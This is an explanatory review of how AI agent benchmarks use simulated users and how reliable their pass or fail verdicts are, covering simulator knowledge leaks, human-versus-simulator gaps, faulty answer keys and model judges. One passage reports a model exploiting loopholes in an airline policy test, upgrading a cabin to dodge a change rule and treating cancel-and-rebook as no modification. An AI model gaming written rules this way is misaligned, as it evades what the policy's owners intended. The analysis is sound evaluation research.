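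The simulator kept to its limits well. Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 of its replies in the simpler tasks and judged four to be wrong. Their standard was whether a person with the same stored knowledge would have replied similarly, but a real person knows more than a list of prepared answers. Suppose an agent asks the owner of the leaking kettle whether she would accept a replacement. She could answer at once, but a simulator with no matching entry would tell the agent to decide for itself. Chen and colleagues don't penalise extra questions, but an agent that asks a sensible one can still learn nothing from the reply.

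### False reports

Some of the stored answers in AppWorld-UL are deliberately false. In one task, the agent asks which recent orders to return, and the user says the last 32, but the account contains fewer than that. If the agent points this out, the user corrects the number to four. The false answer is a fair test because the agent can check it against the order history.

An accidental false report is harder to interpret when the agent has no other source of information. If John said his signal was back while the phone still had no service, the agent would probably stop and then fail the final check, because it had only his report to rely on. If he reported no signal after a successful repair, the agent might keep changing settings and break something. Before blaming the agent for a failure like this, a tester needs to know what the simulated user saw, what it reported, and whether the agent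 could have verified the report.

### Users who read the agent's work

Programmers who use coding agents often look at the code, so a realistic simulator should be able to do the same. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), for example, the simulated user receives a snapshot of the agent's changes and can search and read the files in it. This access creates a new risk, because a simulator that compares the agent's work with a known solution can steer the agent towards that solution.

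In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to base the simulated user's knowledge on a real user's. They reconstructed 109 programming tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user reads a summary of the agent's actions, its latest reply and its changes to the code. It also has an analysis of the recorded session, which sets out what the original user wanted and what prompted each follow-up message. It stays silent by default, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to inspect something outside the code. It can't edit files or interrupt.

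According to *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), SWE-Together keeps the content and order of the recorded messages and varies only their timing. *SWE-WhatIf* instead generates replies from the user's intentions and conditions, so the simulated user can respond when a new agent takes a different path. This allows more relevant feedback, but it also lets the simulator invent more.

In SWE-Together, a model judge, not the simulated user, decides whether the agent passed by scoring the final code against a list of goals fixed in advance. But the user's corrections can improve that code, so Wu and colleagues also count them, giving less weight to mild hints. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of runs with an average of 1.38 corrections, and MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% with 2.17. If corrections help, the difference in pass rates understates the difference in ability, because the weaker model received more of them.

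*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) gives the simulated user the full description of a software bug and the reference solution, and shows it the agent's changes after every turn. A second model checks that each of the simulated user's messages guides the agent towards solving the task. The simulated user plays one of three roles: an expert who makes precise corrections, someone who makes vague requests, or someone who changes their mind about the approach.

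Their published conversations about a bug in Astropy, an astronomy software library, show how this can help or hurt an agent. The simulated expert told the agent which file to keep its changes in and dictated a line of code. A person might do that after studying the problem, but the simulated expert had the answer from the beginning. It also ran on a newer model than the agent. An agent that passes after such guidance may have passed because of the simulated expert's help.

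With the vague user, the agent first changed a single line, apparently making the same correction as the reference solution. The user then asked whether it handled every combination, and the agent rewrote much of the code. The user replied, "Looks fine to me." The rewrite had fixed the bug but broken 10 of 13 tests that had passed before, so the agent failed. A better agent would have defended its first change or found a way to run the tests, but it was still the user's doubt that prompted the rewrite, and the work ended when the user approved it.

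These conversations come from a pilot with 11 tasks. Agents solved four tasks with the expert, four with the user who changed their mind, three with the vague user, and three with the original description and no user. They solved one task with all three users but not alone, and another only when they had no user. With one run per combination, chance could explain either result, so the pilot doesn't show whether access to the solution helps agents on balance.

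Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cowork-Gym*, go further and let the simulated user edit the agent's files. Their system, developed at Alibaba mainly for training agents, generates artificial office and software projects. For example, the user may read a first analysis and then replace the data table behind it, and the agent has to notice and redo the work. A fixed goal state would be wrong after such a change, so the checks calculate the expected result from the source data and what happened in the session.

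Zou and colleagues also try to contain privileged knowledge. Each simulated user has a private profile that limits it to what such a person could reasonably know. One AI agent builds the project and the user's profile, and another writes the checks in a separate environment. A third runs the complete package and looks for leaks of answers, private information or details of the checks. These precautions address deliberate access to the answer, but they don't guarantee that a simulated user will judge a half-finished report as a real colleague would.

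### A world that exists only in a transcript

All the tests described so far have real files or databases that a program can inspect. Such tests take a lot of work to build. AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code, according to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026). Their team at PayPal replaced the database with language models, a method they call proxy state-based evaluation.

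A written scenario gives the starting facts, the user's goal, the expected final state and the agent's expected behaviour. One language model plays the user, and others play the tools, generating plausible results from the scenario. After each tool call, another model infers from the whole history what a database would now contain. At the end, a model judge compares this inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault.

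Chuang and colleagues say that their judges agree with human experts more than 90% of the time. Two experts labelled 50 conversations, and agreement among the experts and the model averaged 90.7% across three questions. It was 94.7% on whether the simulated user had invented facts and 94.7% on whether the simulated tools had, but only 82.7% on whether the agent completed the goal, which determines its score.

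Even 82.7% may overstate the agreement. Chuang and colleagues describe it as the share of conversations on which both experts and the model agreed, but no whole number out of 50 gives that percentage. The figure does match 124 out of 150, and three raters judging 50 conversations produce 150 pairs of verdicts. If it is the share of pairs that agreed, all three raters agreed on 37 of the 50 conversations, or 74%.

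The 94.7% agreement figures are weak evidence for a different reason. By the model judge's count, the simulated user invented facts in 0.67% of conversations and the tools did so in 1.33%. A sample of 50 would contain about one such case in total, so a judge that never reported an invention could reach similar agreement.

Agreement with experts suggests that the model usually reads a transcript much as they do. In a separate check that supports this, three annotators examined 50 of the inferred states and found 92% correct by majority vote. But the experts, like the model, had no database to consult. If a simulated tool accepts a payment that PayPal's real systems would reject, everyone who reads the transcript will see a successful payment.

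Agreement also doesn't show that the scenario itself is right. In the paper's main example, Sarah Cook wants white running shoes that she can afford from her account balance of $100. If the balance is too low, she wants the agent to add money, which she always does $200 at a time, but not to buy anything yet. The only suitable pair costs $139. Under the scenario, the agent is supposed to raise the balance to $300 and show her no shoes, on the grounds that they cost more than $100. Yet an agent that added the money and then showed her the $139 pair would arguably have done what she asked. An expert who judged by the scenario would fail that agent, and so would the model.

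The scores also depend on which models run the simulation. When Chuang and colleagues changed the models behind the user, the tools and the judge, GPT-5's success rate fell from 85.8% to 75.8% in one configuration and rose to 86.6% in another. In the first configuration, a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 65.6% to 53.8%. The five agents they compared ranked in the same order throughout. A company could reasonably use such a test to choose between two agents whose scores differ widely, but not to estimate what share of its customers either would serve correctly.

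## Do agents succeed as often with people as with simulated users?

Two studies have compared people with simulated users on τ-bench, keeping the agent, the tasks and the state check the same. One is by Seshadri and colleagues, and the other, which is larger, is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Both paid people to role-play users with an assigned goal. In both, the agent succeeded less often with people than with most of the simulated users, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model played the user.

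### A shop agent with customers in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers of τ-bench's online shop. The agent ran on GPT-4o. Each participant attempted four of 18 tasks selected from the 115 retail tasks. The researchers replaced customers' names with codes such as "b63" and removed remarks about personality so that neither people nor simulators would imitate a described character. Participants had to pursue every request in the script without making up facts, but could otherwise write as they normally would.

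The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants and in 50.0% of runs on the same tasks with a simulated user. This difference of about five points is smaller than the effect of choosing another simulator. When the researchers ran all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports a wider range, from 64.4% to 79.6%, for a newer agent based on GPT-5.5, again with only the simulated user changed. A shop that tests its agent with a single simulator can't tell where in such a range its result lies.

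Among US participants, the agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the difference grew with age. The table shows the same pattern in how often the agent took a correct action but got a detail of it wrong, for example by exchanging an item for the wrong version.

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Difference |
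|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 27.9% | 36.8% | 8.9 points |
| 35–54 | 24.5% | 37.8% | 13.3 points |
| 55 and over | 23.2% | 45.8% | 22.6 points |

With simulated users, the figure averaged 32.2%, which at every age is too high for speakers of Standard American English and too low for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The cause of the difference is unclear. Speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English wrote messages of almost the same length and were about equally polite, and the statistical models adjusted for education and experience with AI. However, the study kept only White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Participants outside the US were all aged 18 to 34. Overall, simulated users were the poorest stand-ins for speakers of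 African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for difficulty. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures and the user alone for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the user alone for 62.2%. People were ambiguous, misunderstood things or carried out only part of the script. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see too few of the problems that unclear customers cause. But these figures also cast some doubt on the success rate measured with people, because a participant can forget to request a return that the script calls for, while a real customer who doesn't request one may not want it.

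### Calibration error

Overall success rates can agree even when a simulator is wrong about most tasks, because overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. Both studies therefore report calibration error, which is the average gap between an agent's success rates with simulated users and with people, taken over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. They adapted it from a measure of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The formula is

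calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, s_b is the agent's success rate with simulated users in that group, and h_b is its success rate with people. The vertical bars make every gap positive.

Suppose a shop has 50 tasks in three groups:

| Group | Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap | Gap × share of tasks |
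|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10 | 10% | 30% | 20 | 4 |
| Medium | 20 | 60% | 45% | 15 | 6 |
| Easy | 20 | 90% | 85% | 5 | 2 |

The calibration error is 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 percentage points. The overall success rates are 62% with simulated users and 58% with people, a difference of only 4 points.

Seshadri and colleagues found a calibration error of 15.1 points for their US participants. Even a good simulator is unlikely to score zero, because chance makes any two measured success rates differ and the formula counts every difference as error. For reference, Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of people with one another and found an error of 8.1 points. When GPT-4o played the user, the error was 9.6 points, so it predicted the results of a group of people almost as well as another group did. This comparison probably makes the simulators look slightly better than they are, because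 each simulator ran every task three times, which reduces chance variation, while each group of people did every task once.

The same study found much larger errors for some other models, up to 33.9 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures are not directly comparable with the 15.1 points from Seshadri and colleagues, who used a different agent, fewer tasks and different groups.

### Are simulated users too pessimistic about hard tasks?

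Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users underestimate the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. At least part of this pattern probably comes from how the study sorted its tasks, so it may not show that real customers help the agent complete tasks that seem nearly impossible in simulation.

The researchers ran each task five times with a simulated user and sorted the tasks by the number of successes. Tasks with no successes formed the hardest group. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵), so this group tends to include tasks the agent can do but failed by bad luck. When people take the simulated user's place on those tasks, the success rate will rise above zero even if people and simulated users are equivalent. Similarly, the agent passed some tasks five times out of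 five by luck, and its success rate on those will fall. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones.

The problem arises only if the same runs were used to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. That seems to be the case here, because the six groups have simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and with equal numbers of tasks in each, the average is exactly the 50.0% the study reports. In the hardest group, the success rate with people then can't be lower than the simulated rate, which is 0%.

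A calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the agent's long-run success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across tasks, and are the same with people as with simulated users. Tasks with k successes in five simulated runs then have an average long-run rate of (k + 1)/7, which is 14% for tasks with no successes and 86% for tasks with five. Comparing these averages with the simulated rates of k/5 gives a calibration error of about 8.6 points, even though the simulator is assumed to be perfect. This is more than half of the 15.1 points the study found. The true spread is unknown, and the effect would be smaller if the agent nearly always passed or nearly always failed each task.

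The sorting was unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks again, 11 of them moved to a different group. The researchers take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but chance could explain most of the moves. If an agent passes a task half the time, two sets of five runs will give different numbers of successes about three times in four. Even if it passes 90% of the time, the numbers will differ in just over half of cases.

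A fair test would use one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and another to compare with people. Zhou and colleagues come close by grouping tasks according to the agent's average success across all 31 simulators, so bad luck with one simulator barely affects the grouping. But their calibration errors don't show whether the agent succeeded more often with people or with simulators in each group, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim about the hardest tasks.

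The smaller claim, that the agent did somewhat worse with people overall, is better supported. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same 18 tasks four more times with slightly different instructions for the simulated user, such as a name and city from a particular country. They did not use these runs to choose the tasks. The agent's success rates ranged from 46.7% to 55.6%, all above the 45.2% for US participants, although the lowest was less than two percentage points higher.

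### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 on 165 τ-bench tasks from the shop and the airline. They recruited 451 US adults and divided them into three groups that each covered every task once, giving 495 conversations. They then ran the same agent with 31 language models in the user's role.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, and its highest success rate was 77.8%. That 14-point gap is the largest for any simulator, and the typical gap is smaller. The human figure has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, which is too small to explain a 14-point gap. But every simulator is compared with that figure, so if the agent did unusually badly with this sample of people by chance, all the simulators would look too easy.

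Two features of the design may have raised the human success rate and so narrowed the gap with simulated users. First, a model judge screened the conversations, and the researchers kept only those in which participants had played their part well and answered a survey responsibly. In a trial on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 15, but a researcher considered six of those acceptable. Screening probably removed some participants who gave wrong or incomplete information, as some real customers do. Second, participants could see traces of the agent's reasoning and tool use, which the simulated user in τ-bench cannot see. Someone who sees that a search has failed can offer another detail before the agent asks.

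Success in these figures means a match with τ-bench's goal state, and the participants themselves often disagreed with that verdict.

### Politeness, short answers and complaints

Zhou and colleagues think that simulators give agents an "easy mode" by being more cooperative than people. They used word lists and search patterns to count features of the users' messages:

| Behaviour | People | Simulated user | Model playing the user |
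|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite expression such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% | GPT-4o |
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | GPT-4o |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | GPT-4o |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | GPT-4o |
| Share of the user's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | GPT-5 mini, on 50 tasks |

In one task, the customer Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, a participant typed only a name and postcode. The agent couldn't find the account, so the participant tried a user ID, and later couldn't say which order the purifier was in. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message,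 and finished in three turns.

Front-loading nearly doubled an agent's success rate in AppWorld-UL. The last row of the table measures it by the share of words in the first two messages, which is an imperfect measure because that share is higher in short conversations. A simulated user who gets quick answers from the agent will score higher than a person who has to keep explaining, even if both began the same way.

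When simulating a user, GPT-4o sometimes expressed uncertainty theatrically. In a task about exchanging a set of luggage, it wrote about possibly being "cursed with bad luck today". A human participant with the same task asked once whether the exchange was possible and then supplied the details.

People and simulators also responded differently when an agent made a mistake. After the agent brought up the wrong flight booking, a participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised for not knowing which booking it needed and told the agent to add three bags to the one it had found. Zhou and colleagues describe a general pattern in which simulators quietly change approach and people complain. Their evidence is weaker here than for politeness or short messages, because they counted complaints and changes of approach in all messages, not just those that followed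 an agent's mistake. The pattern also varies between models. On the 50 tasks in the last row of the table, GPT-5 mini changed approach less often than people did (8% of messages against 12%), and both used emotional language in 1.3% of messages.

Other studies also find that simulators differ in this respect. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots from the WildChat collection and had simulators write the user's next message. Real users objected more after the assistant had challenged one of their positions. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less and tended to restate its request. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to the real users.

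The finding on politeness is more consistent. Seshadri and colleagues found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's. The difference in message length depends more on the setting. In their study, simulated users averaged 13.4 words per message, and the groups of people averaged between 11 and 15. *AutoSim* (2026), a paper on conversational search, reports that a model asked to play a user averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users.

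These counts don't prove that cooperative behaviour caused the agent's higher success rate. Zhou and colleagues infer this from finding both in the same simulators, but the link is looser than the phrase "easy mode" suggests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the user, calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people. Yet its communication style was among the least human of the 31 models. It scored 26 out of 100 for similarity to people, while groups of people scored 87 against one another. A simulator can evidently sound very unlike a customer and still predict fairly well how often an agent succeeds. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues report behaviour and outcomes separately as well as combining them in a single User-Sim Index.

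### Low success rates without realistic users

Four of the 31 simulators were specialised models, trained to imitate users or human conversation. With all four, the agent succeeded less often than with people. This might mean that these models are more realistic because they are more demanding. Li and colleagues interpret an earlier study of trained user models this way in their survey of models that predict textual environments. They write that more realistic users lower an assistant's apparent performance by exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide.

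Zhou and colleagues reject this explanation for their own results and attribute the low success rates to the specialised models' limited ability to follow complicated scripts. One of these models, UserLM-8B, did not behave like a realistically difficult customer. It sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It included 4.8 names, numbers or similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and expressed certainty in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

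A simulator that loses track of its script lowers the agent's success rate, because even a perfect agent can miss the goal state when the user gives it wrong details, as in the kettle example. In UserProxyBench, simulated users seldom departed from their goal, but when they did, the agent's pass rate was 51.5 points lower on average. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) treats staying on task and sounding natural as separate qualities, and finds that ordinary assistants prompted to play users cover their tasks well but struggle to sound natural.

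Zhou and colleagues did not test their explanation directly, for example by discarding the runs in which a simulator broke its script. The two interpretations may also suit different settings. The earlier study of trained user models used mathematics and programming conversations, where a slightly garbled request may still be usable, whereas an order number has to be exact. Either way, a success rate close to the human one isn't enough to show that a simulator is realistic, because mistakes that no customer would make can produce the same rate.

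### People and simulated patients using medical chatbots

The gap can be much larger outside customer service. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. People in the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

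Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each group gave 600 answers.

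Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They gave it a scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, consult one of the chatbots and answer the same two questions. It did this ten times for each combination of scenario and chatbot, or 300 times in total.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
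|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participant with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a chatbot | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people without one, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. At least for naming conditions, the simulation came closer to the human results than testing the chatbots alone did, but it still overestimated them by more than 26 points.

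The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all or none of the simulated participants chose the right course of action, whereas people's answers varied. For each chatbot, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating people's results to the simulated ones. By this fit, people using GPT-4o had a success rate about 33 percentage points higher on a scenario that every simulated participant got right than on one that they all got wrong. For Command R+, the difference was 20 points, but the margin of error included zero. For naming conditions, people's results were unrelated to the simulated ones with every chatbot.

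People lost information at two stages. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, people began by giving only part of the necessary information. Partly as a result, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people. People then often left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. A simulated patient may do better at this second stage because it runs on a model that knows a lot of medicine, whatever its instructions say. In τ-bench, the agent itself makes the final change to the database, so a customer can't spoil the result by ignoring good advice. This may be one reason the gap was smaller there.

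Bean and colleagues collected the human data in 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how well people use current chatbots. The newer studies of customer service suggest that the difference between simulated and human users persists with newer models, but nobody has shown that it is still as large in medicine.

### The limits of role-play

The participants in all these studies pursued an assigned goal, and none risked their own money or health. Bean and colleagues note that their participants did not feel the urgency and stress of a person with life-threatening symptoms.

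τ-bench's scripts are also detailed and sometimes strange. In one of them, a customer who has just won the lottery wants to upgrade every item to the most expensive option, but with shoes of the same size. A participant with this script on the screen can copy all the facts into the first message, which makes the agent's job easier than it would be with a real customer. The same participant can also overlook the remark about the shoes, which a real customer would be unlikely to do, since the shoes have to fit. Role-play can therefore push the measured success rate in either direction.

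*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tries to make role-play more natural. In its study, 36 people held 239 conversations based on τ²-bench's shop and airline tasks. Instead of giving participants the whole script at the start, the interface revealed facts and constraints gradually, and a language model suggested next steps, which they could ignore. This prevents people from reciting the script in their first message, but it also lets a language model influence what they say and when, which is part of what such a study is meant to measure. The two versions of the agent succeeded in 29.5% and 36.4% of conversations, much less often than the 63.6% that Zhou and colleagues found. But the agents and tasks differ as well as the method, so the comparison doesn't show what the new method changed.

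### One agent per study

Seshadri and colleagues tested people only with an agent based on GPT-4o, and Zhou and colleagues only with one based on GPT-5.2. Their results show how far a simulator misjudges one agent, but not whether it would correctly pick the better of two, which is mainly what a shop choosing between two suppliers needs to know. If a simulator overstates every agent's success by ten points, the better agent still scores higher. But a simulator that gives so much information unprompted that an agent rarely has to ask questions may favour an agent that is bad at asking them.

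Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by running five of their simulators with a second agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simulators that had seemed most like people with the first agent mostly still did with the second. However, no people talked to the Gemini agent, so the researchers compared these runs with human conversations with the GPT-5.2 agent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's calibration error fell from 33.9 points with the first agent to 10.5 with the second. A simulator that looks accurate with one agent may look much worse with another, so a shop can't assume that a published calibration error applies to its own agent.

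## How often is the verdict wrong?

The comparisons between people and simulated users relied on the state check's verdicts, which can be wrong. The simulated user may depart from its script, the task or its goal state may contain a mistake, or the database may not record what mattered. Several studies have measured these errors, mostly on τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench.

### Simulated users that depart from the script

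Barres and colleagues had annotators check 200 τ²-bench conversations for mistakes by the simulated user, with two annotators for each conversation. GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. The annotators checked whether the user, in each message, followed its script and general instructions, used its tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally. They classed a mistake as critical if it made the task impossible, as when the user asks for something that contradicts its goal, and as benign if the agent could still succeed.

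| Tests | Conversations | Any mistake | Critical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom figures to the mock phone, which leaves the simulated user less to improvise. The drop in all mistakes, from 40% in the shop to 16%, is too large to explain by chance. The drop in critical mistakes is less certain, because it is a drop from six conversations to three. With 50 conversations, an observed rate of 12% is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 24%.

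Some of the "benign" mistakes may still have affected the verdict. Front-loading, for instance, makes the agent's job easier without making the task impossible, so it could turn a failure into a success. The table shows only how often a mistake could turn a success into a failure.

Estimates of how many failures are the simulator's fault vary widely. Yao and colleagues blamed the simulated user for 2% to 4% of failed airline conversations in the original τ-bench, and Seshadri and colleagues blamed it alone for 40% of failures in the shop. The τ²-bench figures fall in between. GPT-4.1 failed 44% of airline runs, so a 13% rate of critical mistakes would explain about 30% of its failures if the annotated conversations were typical. The three studies used different models as the customer and different criteria for blame, so anyone using a new simulator has to measure its mistakes separately.

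### The best score a perfect agent could get

A run with a critical mistake counts against the agent however well it performs. If such mistakes occur in a share q of runs, independently of one another, a perfect agent passes k runs in a row with probability

(1 − q)^k

With the shop's rate of 12%, this is 88% for one run and 0.88⁴, or about 60%, for four.

| Tests | Critical mistakes | Limit for 1 run | Limit for 4 runs | Limit for 8 runs |
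|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 13% | 87% | 57% | 33% |
| Shop | 12% | 88% | 60% | 36% |
| Telecom | 6% | 94% | 78% | 61% |

A tester who saw a pass^4 of 60% would probably call the agent unreliable, although the simulator alone could have caused the whole shortfall.

The 60% limit for four runs assumes that mistakes are independent, but they probably cluster in tasks with confusing scripts. If the simulator made critical mistakes on the same 12% of tasks in every run and none on the others, the limit would be 88% for any number of runs. The limit for k runs is the average of (1 − qᵢ)^k over all tasks, where qᵢ is the rate of critical mistakes on task i. Because this function is convex, uneven rates can only raise the average, so 60% is the lowest limit for four runs that an average rate of 12% allows. If a quarter of the tasks had a rate of 48% and the rest had none, the limit would be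 about 77%.

The same reasoning gives a rough correction for a single run. GPT-4.1 passed 74% of the shop's runs. If 12% of those runs were impossible to pass, it passed about 84% of the rest (0.74 / 0.88). This correction ignores mistakes that helped the agent. If an agent reliably scores above the limit, the simulator must be making fewer critical mistakes than the tester assumed.

### Tests that an idle agent can pass

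The task may be a poor test even when the simulated user keeps to its script. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten agent benchmarks against a checklist. They asked whether completing a task requires the ability being tested, and whether a pass means the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws on the first point and seven on the second.

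In τ-bench, an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. In these tasks, the agent should leave the database unchanged and doesn't have to state any particular information. For example, a customer may ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The idle agent's airline score is higher than the 35% that Zhu and colleagues cite for an agent based on GPT-4o. The idle agent also gets the same result on every attempt, so its airline pass^k stays at 38% for every k, while the scores of real agents fall as k rises.

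An agent that printed out all the data would do slightly better, scoring 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks. It would pass some information checks because those checks search only for a short string, such as "4".

The state check correctly requires the database to stay unchanged in these tasks, but a pass is not evidence that the agent knows the airline's rules. An agent that passes 28 of the 50 airline tasks (56%) might have passed all 19 that an idle agent passes and only 9 of the other 31. Testers can avoid this misreading by reporting results for the two groups separately. Zhu and colleagues also recommend publishing a trivial agent's score for comparison.

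### Wrong answers in the answer key

Zhu and colleagues accepted that τ-bench's goal states were correct and unique, citing the original paper's manual checks. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), another audit from the same year, re-examined the airline and shop tasks, found otherwise, and published a corrected set, τ-Bench Verified.

In one shop task, the recorded solution exchanged an item for an identical one, which the policy forbids. In an airline task, it gave the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and the customer wanted neither. In both cases, an agent could pass only by breaking the policy as the recorded solution did. Some scripts still left it unclear which payment card to use.

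Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents, lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks on its *Benchmark* page as having known problems, and now bases its main results on the other 26. Some of the excluded tasks have wrong passenger details in the answer key, some have answers that cancel flights the policy protects, and some are impossible because they concern dates in the past. The τ-bench project's software page, *tau2 bench*, reports more than 75 fixes to airline, shop and banking tasks in the newer τ³-bench.

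Faulty answer keys cause a larger share of failures as agents improve. Suppose 10% of tasks have a key that rejects correct work. If an agent solves 40% of the sound tasks, the faulty keys cause 10 of every 64 failures, or about 16%. If it solves 95%, they cause 10 of every 14.5, or about 69%. A developer who studies a strong agent's failures may therefore find mostly errors in the test.

### A solution the authors did not foresee

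A goal state can also follow the policy but leave out another defensible outcome. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes such a case from τ²-bench's airline tests. A customer wanted to move a basic economy booking by two days. The airline doesn't allow flight changes in that class, so the expected outcome was a refusal. But the policy lets any customer change cabin and lets customers in higher classes change flights. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights, which the test scored as a failure.

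Anthropic called the solution legitimate. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes the company's system card, a safety report on the model, which describes the same solution as a loophole. The system card also mentions a second loophole, in which the model treated cancelling and rebooking as something other than a modification.

Whether the verdict was wrong depends on what the airline wants. It might welcome the extra revenue from an upgrade, or it might want basic economy bookings to stay fixed so that customers have a reason to pay more at the outset. The written policy permits each step separately and doesn't mention the combination. If a real company's test turned up such a case, whoever is responsible for the policy would have to decide. The people who wrote the test could then accept the second outcome or close the gap in the policy.

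### Several verdicts on the same runs

The audits looked for faults in tasks, so they don't show how often a verdict on an actual run is wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. The study tested agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 90 of τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks, in 2,160 runs total, and scored every run in several ways.

One verdict came from the benchmark's own state check. Another came from a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the conversation and the log of tool calls but not the goal state or the policy. A company that monitors real conversations is in roughly the same position, because nobody has written a goal state for them. The third verdict came from a simple rule that used no model. A run passed if the task called for a database change and any change occurred, or if the task called for none and none occurred.

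The model judge and the state check agreed on 56.2% of runs. Passing every run would have produced 53.4% agreement, so the judge was hardly better than no judge at all. It passed about 96% of all runs, including 92.3% of those that failed the state check. When it judged the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so repeating the judgment would correct very few of its errors.

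To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the runs and then resolved their disagreements. They saw the policy, the conversation and the database changes, but not the goal state or any evaluator's verdict. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs. The table compares each evaluator's verdicts with the final labels, which record whether the agent handled the task correctly. The model judges in the table read complete transcripts, whereas the judge in the main experiment read shortened versions of long ones.

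| Evaluator | Agreed with people | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0 of 11 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 38.5% | 1.1% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0 of 11 |

By this measure, the state check was wrong in about 18% of runs, with a margin of error from 12% to 25%. It passed some incorrect runs and failed some correct ones. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall success rate was nearly right. The check passed 53% of runs, and the agents handled about 57% correctly according to the human labels.

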